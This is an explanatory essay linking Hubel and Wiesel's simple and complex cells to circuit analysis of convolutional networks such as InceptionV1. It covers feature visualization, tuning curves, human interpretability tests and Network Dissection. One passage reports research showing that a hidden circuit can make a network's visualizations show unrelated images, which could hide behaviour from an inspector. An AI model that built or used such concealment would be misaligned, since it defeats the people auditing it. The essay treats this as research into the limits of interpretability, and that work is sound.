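# Hubel and Wiesel's visual hierarchy and the circuits of convolutional networks

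## What Hubel and Wiesel found and how it became a model for image networks

Starting in 1958, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the electrical activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. They found that many of these cells respond to a line or edge at one particular angle and to little else. Some cells required a more elaborate stimulus than others, and Hubel and Wiesel proposed that these cells receive their input from cells that respond to simpler stimuli. They shared in the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

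Their proposal grew into a general account of vision in brains and machines, in which early stages detect edges, later stages combine edges into shapes, and the last stages recognize objects. Engineers built image-recognition programs on this plan. The most successful of these, convolutional neural networks, still follow it in outline, but they learn their detectors from example images, so nobody decides in advance what each detector will respond to. Researchers can check the account part by part in these networks because they can inspect every detector and connection, which nobody can yet do in a cat or a monkey.

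### The recordings

When Hubel and Wiesel started work at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, physiologists understood the output of the retina fairly well. Stephen Kuffler, whose laboratory they joined, had shown that the cells that carry signals out of the eye have round receptive fields. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Light on the centre of the field excites the cell and light on the surround suppresses it, or the reverse. Cells in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, have the same kind of field. Hubel and Wiesel planned to apply Kuffler's method, mapping fields with small spots of light, to cells in the cortex.

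For about a month the cortical cells hardly responded to the spots. Then, as Hubel (1981) recalled in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, a cell suddenly fired at a great rate while he and Wiesel were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into their optical instrument. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow was within a narrow range of angles. They kept recording from that cell for nine hours, then took months to convince themselves that they had not found an optical artefact.

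For their first full paper, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel used twenty-four cats under light anaesthesia. A drug paralysed the eye muscles to keep the image in place on the retina, and a sharpened tungsten wire picked up the impulses of one cell at a time. They shone a spot about one degree wide on one point after another and noted whether firing rose or fell. The findings rest on forty-five cells, each studied for two to nine hours. The maps showed excitatory and inhibitory areas, as in the retina, but here the areas lay side by side in strips. In one cell, a spot in the middle of the field produced a weak response, and a spot eight degrees wide that covered the whole field produced none. A vertical slit of light, one degree by eight, produced a strong response because it filled the excitatory strip and missed the inhibitory flanks.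 The same slit turned to the horizontal produced no response because it covered a little of the strip and a lot of the flanks.

Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cells into 233 simple cells and 70 complex cells. A simple cell's response to other stimuli can be predicted from a map made with spots of light. Both the angle and the position of a line matter to its response, and turning the line by more than five to ten degrees usually cut the response sharply or abolished it. Such a map did not predict the responses of complex cells. A complex cell responds to a line or edge of one orientation anywhere in a whole region. One fired to a vertical edge with light on its left anywhere along about sixteen degrees of the visual field, but did not respond when light filled the field.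 Another responded to a thin horizontal slit and stopped responding as the slit grew wider, although adding up the light over an excitatory region would have predicted a stronger response.

Hubel and Wiesel's count of 233 simple cells may be too high. They studied 117 of these cells mainly with moving stimuli, and acknowledged that closer study might have shown some of the 117 to be complex cells.

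In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel added a third class, hypercomplex cells, which they first saw in the two areas next to the cat's primary visual cortex. These cells respond to a line of limited length, and respond less when the line extends too far. Hubel and Wiesel regarded them as the next rank after complex cells, but another physiologist, Bogdan Dreher, found cells with the same sensitivity to length that were simple in every other respect. By 1981 Hubel preferred to speak of "end-stopped" simple cells and "end-stopped" complex cells, treating this sensitivity as a property that either kind of cell can have rather than as the mark of a third rank.

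Hubel and Wiesel next studied six spider monkeys and sixteen macaques. In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex* (1968), they reported the same classes of cell in very different proportions. Of 272 macaque cells, 25 were definitely simple, 177 complex and 53 hypercomplex. They doubted that the low number of simple cells was accurate, because simple cells seemed to be small and hard to isolate with an electrode, and some electrode tracks had stopped short of the depth where such cells are common.

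### The wiring they proposed

Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 explanation has two steps. In the first, several thalamic cells excite one cortical cell, called a simple cell. The thalamic cells' receptive fields have round centres that lie along a straight line. A slit of light along that line excites the simple cell strongly because it falls on every centre at once, whereas a slit across the line falls on only one or two. The surrounds of the thalamic fields combine to form the simple cell's inhibitory flanks.

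In the second step, many simple cells with the same orientation excite one further cell, called a complex cell. The simple cells' fields lie staggered across a region, so a correctly oriented line anywhere in the region excites at least one of them, and through it the complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel noticed that the complex cell is less selective about position than the cells that excite it, whereas each earlier stage had been more selective than the one before. They suggested that when a shape moves a little, its borders still excite many of the same complex cells, so a still higher cell connected to that combination could respond to the shape wherever it falls. The animal would then not need thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position.

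In his Nobel lecture, Hubel used the example of a white egg on a dark background. Cells whose receptive fields lie wholly inside the egg are unaffected, and cells whose fields lie on its border respond if the border there has the matching orientation. When the egg shifts slightly, the set of active simple cells changes a lot, much more than the set of active complex cells.

Nobody had traced any of these connections. Hubel and Wiesel wrote that they had no direct evidence on how the cortex transforms its input, and they called their diagrams "obviously tentative". They inferred the wiring from the resemblance between simple and complex fields, with some support from anatomy. Cells with the same orientation sit together in columns that run through the depth of the cortex, so the cells that the proposed wiring would connect are close to one another. Simple cells were also abundant, and complex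 cells rare, in the layer where most thalamic fibres end. In 1968 Hubel and Wiesel wrote out the full chain, from thalamic cells to simple to complex to hypercomplex, and called it "possibly over-simplified".

Thirteen years later, the doubts had grown. Hubel said the circuit behind orientation selectivity was still unknown, and he now considered the scarcity of simple cells in monkeys a major difficulty for the hierarchy. He suggested that the monkey cortex might skip the simple-cell step, and that separate branches of one complex cell might perform the function of separate simple cells. Later neuroscientists have disputed the wiring on other grounds, but by then the hierarchy's influence on engineering was already well under way.

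### From the cortex to computer models

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, published the Neocognitron in 1980 and explicitly modeled it on Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. It alternates layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells", named after simple and complex cells. An S-cell responds to one small pattern at one place, and a sheet of S-cells with identical connections covers the image. A C-cell responds when any S-cell in a small patch of that sheet responds. Fukushima then repeated the pair of layers, with C-cells as the input to new S-cells, because he assumed that later stages of the visual hierarchy repeat the step from simple to complex. He trained the network without labels by repeatedly showing it a set of patterns.

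Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs kept the local fields, the identical copies at every position and the gradual loss of exact location, but changed how the network learns. In their 1989 network for reading handwritten postcode digits, all the connections were learned by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each connection contributed to an error on a labelled example and adjusts it accordingly. Fukushima had chosen a rule to give his S-cells their role, whereas LeCun's network learned only from its errors, so researchers had to find out afterwards what its detectors responded to.

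Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published HMAX, a model of the brain, in 1999. It starts from fixed oriented filters and again alternates the two kinds of layer, up to units that respond to particular views of particular objects. Its name comes from the rule for the complex-like units, which pass on the maximum of their inputs rather than the sum. Many weak partial matches can add up to the same total as one good match, but taking the maximum lets the best match set the response, so clutter elsewhere in the field has little effect. In *Adventures into Terra Incognita*, a textbook chapter on visual cortex, Kreiman describes the general strategy of such models as chaining simple-like and complex-like operations to stay selective while gaining tolerance to changes in the stimulus.

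All three models took a two-step scheme that Hubel and Wiesel had worked out for one area of cortex and extended it to all of object recognition. They also included only forward connections. Kreiman points out that in the brain, nearly every connection from one visual area to another has a counterpart running back, in about equal numbers, and that some connections skip a stage, such as those directly from the first visual area, V1, to V4. The word "layer" can also mislead, because each area of cortex has six anatomical layers, while modellers often treat one layer of a network as equivalent to an entire area.

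### How a convolutional layer works

A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. For example, a 3 by 3 filter in which every row is −1, 2, −1 can be applied to a greyscale image of 6 by 6 pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. If a white vertical line runs under the middle column, the result is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the line runs under the left or right column, the result is −3. The filter fits on the image in sixteen positions, so the results form a 4 by 4 grid.

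Rectification (ReLU) and max pooling usually follow. Rectification replaces every negative number with zero. Max pooling divides the grid into 2 by 2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. For the images below, all rows are the same, so one row is enough to describe the grid.

| Image | Filter result | After rectification | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical line in column 2 | 6, −3, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0 |
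| Vertical line in column 3 | −3, 6, −3, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Vertical line in column 4 | 0, −3, 6, −3 | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| Horizontal line | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| All white | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Like the cell from 1959, the filter responds to a vertical line but not to a horizontal line or uniform light. After pooling, the result is the same whether the line is in column 2 or column 3, as with a complex cell. This tolerance is small, because a line in column 4 falls in the next block and the response moves with it.

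In a real network, training sets the weights, and each filter also has a constant, called the bias, which the network adds before rectification. A layer has many filters. From the second layer on, each filter takes input from all the filters in the previous layer, so a 3 by 3 filter above a layer of 64 filters has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Circuit researchers call one filter, applied at every position, a unit or a neuron. This use of "neuron" is looser than the biological one, since a cortical cell has a single location and its own connections.

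Receptive fields grow with depth. In the example, a filter result depends on 3 by 3 pixels and a pooled value on 4 by 4. On a larger image, the result of a second 3 by 3 filter applied to the pooled values would depend on 8 by 8 pixels.

Researchers have analyzed the inner workings of InceptionV1 more thoroughly than those of any other network. Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google built it in 2014 to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. It has around 10,000 units, according to Distill, the online journal that published most of the early circuit work. Most of that work concerns the network's first five layers. The network takes images 224 pixels square, and its "mixed" layers apply filters of several sizes in parallel.

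| Layer | Units | Filter sizes | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | 7×7 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | 11×11 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | 19×19 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | up to 59×59 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | up to 91×91 |

Max pooling follows conv2d0 and conv2d2. The first pooling step makes the receptive field larger at conv2d1, even though each conv2d1 filter covers a single position and only combines the units below it.

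### The six claims of the hierarchical picture

By the time the picture reached people who study networks it contained six claims, and Hubel and Wiesel had made only some of them.

1. Edges come first. This is Hubel and Wiesel's own claim, at least for the cortex: they took simple cells to be the first cortical stage or a very early one. The round fields of the retina and thalamus come before it.
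2. Pooling gives tolerance. This is theirs too, in the proposal that a complex cell collects the output of staggered simple cells.
3. Complex shapes are composed from simpler ones. Hubel and Wiesel guessed in 1959 that cells for slits and boundaries might converge on cells that need more complex stimuli, but they never followed the idea as far as objects. The familiar version, in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects, belongs to deep learning. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton set it out in a much-read review in 2015.
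4. One unit detects one nameable thing. This comes from the physiologist Horace Barlow.
5. Complexity rises stage by stage. Hubel spoke of a tendency in this direction. Distill gives the stronger form as deep learning's "original narrative", in which each neuron builds a more abstract feature out of those in the layer before.
6. Objects are recognized by their assembled shape. Hubel and Wiesel did speculate about cells for specific forms, which the borders of a form would excite. The claim that this is how a system tells a cat from a car came later, along with the account of parts and objects.

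In his "neuron doctrine" of 1972, Barlow argued that perception rests on the activity of a fairly small number of high-level cells, each of which stands for something about as complex as what a single word names. Hubel rejected the phrase "edge detector", which often leads people to credit him and Wiesel with this idea. He said that his cells signal the direction of a short piece of contour and "are no more line detectors than they are curve detectors". He thought that if the perception of a line depends on these cells at all, it depends on a whole set of them, and he called how later stages read such a set "a complete mystery".

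Some of the claims could also be false while others are true. A network could detect edges first and pool them as Fukushima intended, yet have no unit that represents a single thing. Another could build good shape detectors but still classify photographs mostly by the fur and foliage in them.

### Circuit analysis

Circuit analysis tries to work out what a network computes from its individual units and the weights between them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a property of the image that a unit, or a weighted combination of units, responds to, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. An earlier feature excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative, so researchers who know both features can read the connection as a step in an algorithm. AI safety researchers took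 this up because behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A network can pass every test for reasons that stop holding after its release, and someone who could read its internal steps might catch this beforehand. Image classifiers pose little danger themselves, but they are useful for practice because they are small enough for a group to examine unit by unit, and anyone can look at a picture and judge whether a supposed curve detector has found a curve.

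## Methods borrowed from visual neuroscience and what they can show

To interpret the weight between two units, a researcher needs to know what each unit responds to. Circuit researchers learn this much as Hubel and Wiesel did, by presenting images and recording responses. Circuit researchers also know the network's weights, so they can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change a unit's response. They can then build a stimulus that the unit responds to instead of searching for one.

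### Feature visualization

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced this technique in 2009, and it now goes by the name of feature visualization or activation maximization. A computer starts from an image of random noise. It works out for each pixel whether a lighter or darker value would increase the unit's response, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats the procedure many times. In symbols, it searches for the image x that maximizes

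a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's response, usually averaged over all positions, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that, without a penalty, the method produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still excite the unit strongly. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly to make a network misclassify them. Pooling and filters that skip positions seem to be part of the cause, because both leave a checkerboard pattern in the calculated pixel changes.

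Researchers call the remedies regularizers. One penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image a little at every step. This suppresses fine noise but also genuine edges, which is a problem when the unit detects edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step, so that a pattern survives only if the unit still responds to it afterwards. (Strictly, this changes a(x), not R(x).) A stronger remedy is to train a separate generative model on photographs and search only among images it can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it is then unclear how much of a picture comes from the unit and how much from the generative model.

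For most of their pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 optimisation steps. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also represented the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves, scaled to equal energy, instead of as a grid of pixels. This change improved the pictures and made them develop faster, but the researchers could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also led to different pictures.

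Each of these remedies builds in an assumption about what an image should look like. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network.

A single optimized image can also mislead by leaving things out, since a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimize several images at once and reward them for differing. For each image they compute a table G, whose entry for filters i and j is

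G(i, j) = Σ rᵢ(p) · rⱼ(p), summed over all positions p,

where rᵢ(p) is the response of filter i at position p. The entry is large if the two filters tend to respond in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table describes the textures in an image and ignores where they are. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images a and b:

C = − Σ (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖), summed over all pairs with a ≠ b.

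Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two tables, which equals 1 when their entries are in the same proportions. C therefore rises as the images become less alike, and the computer maximizes it together with the unit's response.

For one unit in the layer mixed4a, ordinary optimization produced an image of two eyes under downward-curving edges, which suggests a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that excited it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Because the diversity term rewards differences between images, it can also introduce unrelated objects, such as eyes.

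### Photographs, drawings and tuning curves

A simpler method is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that excite the unit most. These are called dataset examples. Researchers can also look at photographs that excite the unit moderately or hardly at all, whereas optimization normally yields only the extremes. But features often occur together in photographs, which makes it hard to tell which one the unit detects. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah gave the example of a unit for which the most exciting photographs all show dogs' heads. The unit might detect heads, but it might also detect snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Its optimized image combined a snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head, which supports the idea that it detects heads.

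Physiologists usually handle this problem by drawing the stimulus themselves. Hubel and Wiesel could vary the length, width, position or angle of a slit of light while holding its other properties fixed. A tuning curve plots the response against the property being varied. Its peak gives the preferred value, and the width of the peak measures how selective the cell or unit is. Tuning curves also show the weak responses in the middle of a unit's range, which optimized images leave out. In a network the experiment takes seconds and isn't limited by a cell tiring or dying.

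Circuit researchers were slow to adopt tuning curves. In the acknowledgments of *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues thank the vision scientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves, and about the importance of families of neurons. A family is a set of units in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as one shape at different angles. A tuning curve for one unit shows that it responds most to, say, curves that open to the left. Tuning curves for the whole family show whether the next unit starts to respond as this one stops, and so whether the units divide up a single property. InceptionV1's curve detectors divide up orientation in this way, and a similar experiment works for high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse content on the other.

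A tuning curve shows only how a unit responds to properties that the experimenter thought to vary. If a unit responds to curves and also to something quite different, drawings of curves won't reveal the second response. Drawings are also harder to make for later layers. An arc is easy to draw at thirty angles, but Olah and colleagues suggest using a three-dimensional computer model to vary the angle of a dog's head.

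### Interpreting the pictures as a hierarchy

Researchers had the hierarchical picture in mind when they looked at the first visualizations of deeper layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied an eight-layer network they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. To trace a chosen response back to the photograph, they set every other response in the layer to zero, then undo the layers one by one down to the pixels. Max pooling discards the position of the largest value, so they record that position on the way up and put the value back there on the way down. The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the response stand out.

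They did this for a random sample of units, using each unit's nine strongest responses. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and those in layer 3 to textures such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 had units that responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had units that responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varying poses. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the pictures "show the hierarchical nature of the features in the network".

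This is weaker evidence than it looks. Zeiler and Fergus did not measure complexity, so the progression depends on how they described the pictures. Receptive fields also grow with depth, so pictures from later layers cover more of a photograph and contain more things, whatever the unit detects. One of their layer 5 units fits the progression badly. Its nine photographs seemed to have little in common, and the projections showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

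Zeiler and Fergus had stronger evidence that the visualizations show what excites a unit. They slid a grey square over three test photographs and recorded the responses at each position. A unit's response fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in its visualization. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face but not its ball changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". In another, the strongest layer 5 unit responded to the lettering on a car, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel. The unit that responds most strongly to an image may therefore have little influence on how the network classifies it.

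Four years later the progression had become a standard sequence. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing the article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, presents rows of optimized images under the headings edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. The accompanying text describes InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) as using edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects. The headings describe what the images look like, but the idea that the network uses one kind of feature to detect the next is a claim about its connections. Optimized images don't show which earlier units excite a later one, so researchers had to examine the weights to test that claim.

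### Seven kinds of evidence

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain units in the layer mixed3b detect curves. They recommend the same arguments for other features.

| Evidence | What it consists of for a curve detector | Origin | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimized to excite the unit contain curves | Machine learning | Only to calculate pixel changes |
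| Dataset examples | The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle | Visual neuroscience | No |
| Synthetic examples | It responds to drawn curves, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | Visual neuroscience | No |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, the unit stops responding and the next in its family starts | Visual neuroscience | No |
| Feature implementation | Its incoming weights form a recognizable method for detecting curves | Circuit analysis | Yes |
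| Feature use | Later units that depend on it detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals | Circuit analysis | Yes |
| Handwritten circuit | A copy with weights set by hand according to that method behaves much like the original | Circuit analysis | Yes |

The methods from neuroscience all test what a unit responds to, and the last three test how it works and what the network does with it. Physiologists can rarely get evidence like that from the last three, because they would have to trace the connections into and out of a single cell. Olah and colleagues consider the evidence from all seven methods together to be about as strong as the evidence neuroscientists accept. They acknowledge that the unit might still respond to some other stimulus that is rare or has a weak effect.

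Few units have been studied this closely. In his talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, and about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. For most units the evidence consists of optimized images and photographs, so it matters how much people can learn from these.

### Testing the pictures on people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether reference images help people predict what excites a unit. Participants saw reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, some that produced high responses and some that produced low ones. They then chose which of two new photographs excited the unit more. Borowski and colleagues picked these photographs from the two extremes of the unit's responses to give participants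 the best chance of choosing correctly. If the reference images were uninformative, participants would be right half the time.

In Borowski and colleagues' main experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimized reference images and 92 per cent with photographs, which had been included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts and lay people did not differ significantly. Participants did only slightly better on units that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. This is some evidence against the suspicion that published visualizations are unusually clear examples.

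Newer networks have more units and learn from far more images, but this may not make their units clearer. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on 767 units from nine networks and found none of the newer networks easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. Over 1,900 online workers gave more than 130,000 responses, and about 76,000 of these passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, participants scored around 80 per cent on every network, and they scored lower with optimized images on all of them. The optimized images may put newer networks at a disadvantage, because researchers had developed the technique mainly on InceptionV1,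 though Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each network.

They then made the test slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing new photographs from just inside the extremes of the unit's range, with the stronger one at the 99th percentile. Scores dropped steeply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were optimized images. People who can recognize the images that excite a unit most strongly therefore often cannot predict its response to images that excite it a little less.

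*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a flaw in the test with a control experiment. The experiment replaced the strongly exciting reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants still did better than guessing, with 60.0 per cent correct for one of Zimmermann's networks, ResNet-50, and 53.6 per cent for another, ViT-B/32, because they could rule out the new photograph that resembled the images that did not excite the unit. Measuring against these baselines reverses the ranking of the two networks. ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 80 per cent, but ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 was 23 points above.

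This probably inflates the absolute scores of Borowski and colleagues too. Participants scored near chance in a condition with no reference images, but that doesn't rule this out, because the condition removed the images that allow elimination along with the others. The advantage of photographs seems more reliable. In the second experiment, some participants saw only one strongly exciting image and nothing to rule out, and photographs still led to higher scores, 73 per cent against 65.

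Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. Participants saw an optimized image and nine photographs with the exciting regions marked, then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The researchers tested six vision transformers, a newer design that does not rely on convolution. They studied features from a sparse autoencoder rather than single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. On a scale where 50 is chance, features from a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86 in the clicking task, and features from four general-purpose models scored between 71 and about 80. DINOv2 scored lowest, but participants described its features with the most confidence, so a feature can seem clear to people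 who have misunderstood it.

### Visualizations that mislead

Photographs show how a network responds to real input, but optimized images may not. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by building networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 containing a detector that distinguishes photographs from optimized images with 99.49 per cent accuracy. The circuit passes on the response of a feather-detecting unit when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut-detecting unit when the input is an optimized image or the noise from which optimization starts. The combined unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut.

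Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to shuffle the visualizations of the whole last layer, or to make units display the *Mona Lisa*, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing its accuracy. A company could in principle do the same to hide something from an inspector.

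Ordinary networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. A good visualization of the "cat" unit in the last layer ought to excite roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. They compared the two patterns of activity in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. Similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

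This is a serious result for visualizations of whole classes. It is weaker evidence about early units, because Geirhos and colleagues tested only the last layer, where the correct answer is known. The image for a curve detector passes through only a few layers before it reaches the unit, and researchers can check it against drawn curves.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no refinement of the method can remove the underlying problem. Suppose that two units both give their maximum response of 1 to the same vertical line and their minimum of 0 to the same horizontal line, but one responds to a line at 45 degrees with 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Their visualizations are identical, so they can't be used to tell the units apart. The theorem states that for any unit and any rule for predicting responses from the two extremes, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which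 the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. No rule therefore has a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for much simpler functions.

The theorem is about what a visualization can guarantee, and a typical unit may behave much more regularly than the worst case. The practical remedy is to measure the responses in between, as one does to plot a tuning curve. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

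Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, start from real image patches that excite a unit and record how strongly the filters in several layers respond to them. They then optimize an image until its responses have the same distribution, rather than maximizing the unit's response. This removes the repetition of one motif that is common in older visualizations, because real photographs rarely contain it. Matching real images could also reproduce background that merely accompanies the feature, so they weight each response by how much it contributes to the unit. For a unit that detects birds' beaks, the grass behind the bird then counts for little. Participants in their user study found the images easier to understand than those of earlier methods. The method still has trouble with complicated spatial arrangements, so its images don't reliably show whether a unit needs the parts of an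 object to be in the right places.

### Labels from a list

Judging pictures by eye is slow and subjective. David Bau and colleagues automated it in 2017 with Network Dissection, which tests each unit on a collection of images whose contents people have outlined and named. The program finds the name whose outlined regions best match the places where the unit responds, and gives the unit that name if the match is good enough. Bau and colleagues could then compare networks by counting the units that received a name. Colin and colleagues point out that the result depends on which names the collection includes, and that matching a named concept is not the same as being understandable.

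Some of Network Dissection's labels for InceptionV1 are misleading. In mixed3b, the program matched one unit most closely with "cat", but the unit appears to detect whiskers that point to the left. Other units appear, from the photographs that activate them most, to detect curves or boundaries, but the program matched them weakly with whole objects, which a layer so close to the input is unlikely to detect. The match with "cat" is real because cats have whiskers, but a list of everyday nouns rarely includes a word for what an early unit detects. Because Network Dissection in effect assumes the fourth claim of the hierarchical picture, that one unit detects one nameable thing, the number of labels it assigns is poor evidence for that claim.

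### From response to function

Even a correct and complete description of what a unit responds to can leave its function unknown. Terrence Sejnowski and Sidney Lehky raised this problem about the visual cortex in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (1987). They observed that since Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper, people had generally assumed that oriented cells exist to detect the boundaries of objects. But boundaries take up little of most images, while most cells in the visual cortex prefer oriented bars and edges. The same cells also respond, less vigorously, to textures and gradual changes of brightness. The two researchers asked whether these weaker responses might carry useful information too.

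Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small network by backpropagation to determine the curvature of a simple surface from the shading in its image. The task did not involve finding boundaries, but they reported that many of the network's units had receptive fields surprisingly like those of cortical cells that physiologists commonly took for edge or bar detectors. A physiologist who recorded from these units with slits of light would have wrongly concluded that their function was to detect edges or bars.

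The model shows that recordings from real cortical cells would look much the same if the cells computed curvature from shading, but not that they do so. Lehky and Sejnowski argued that to learn a cell's function one must also know its "projective field", the connections it makes with cells at later stages. In a convolutional network these connections are the outgoing weights, which provide the evidence that Olah and colleagues call feature use.

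In layer mixed3a of InceptionV1, some units have incoming and outgoing weights that suggest different roles. These units respond to triangles, and their incoming weights fit this description because they combine line detectors from the previous layer. Their outgoing weights show that later layers mostly use them as detectors of several edges at once, or combine them with many other units to find the boundaries of convex shapes, whereas the hierarchical picture predicts that later layers would use them to build objects with triangular parts.

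## Edge filters and tolerance to position

A network's first layer applies its weights directly to pixels, so a researcher can display each filter as a small picture and see what it detects. This makes the first claim of the hierarchical account, that edges are detected first, the easiest of the six to check. Checking the second claim, that pooling gives tolerance to position, requires only one more layer.

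### Gabor filters and colour contrast

The standard model of a simple cell is the Gabor filter, a patch of parallel stripes that fades towards its edges. Mély and Serre (2016), in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, give its weight at the point (i, j), measured from the centre of the patch, as

w(i, j) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

The distance across the stripes is u = i cos θ + j sin θ, and the distance along them is v = j cos θ − i sin θ. The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential makes them fade. Of the five adjustable numbers, θ sets the orientation, λ the distance from one positive stripe to the next, σ the width of the patch and γ how elongated it is. The phase φ slides the stripes sideways. At φ = 0 a positive stripe runs through the middle with negative stripes on both sides, like the excitatory strip and inhibitory flanks that Hubel and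 Wiesel mapped in 1959. At φ = 90° the weights are positive on one side of the centre and negative on the other, which suits detecting an edge. At φ = 180° every weight has the opposite sign to the one it has at φ = 0.

Mély and Serre note that Gaussian derivatives, which describe the slope of a bell-shaped curve, fit simple cells very well, as Gabor filters do.

Most of the 64 filters in InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, are Gabor filters or colour-contrast units. A colour-contrast unit responds where one colour meets a nearly complementary one, such as blue next to yellow. Circuit researchers found the same two kinds in the first layer of every vision network they examined, but InceptionV1's are less clean than most, with irregular stripes and patches. They suspect that the training signal reached the first layer only weakly, since InceptionV1 predates some methods that now make deep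 networks easier to train, but nobody can rerun the original training to check.

The first claim is right about InceptionV1 if "edges" includes boundaries between colours. The primary visual cortex also has colour-sensitive cells, including some that red light excites and green light inhibits, so the colour units depart more from the slogan than from the biology.

### Why the filters come in opposite pairs

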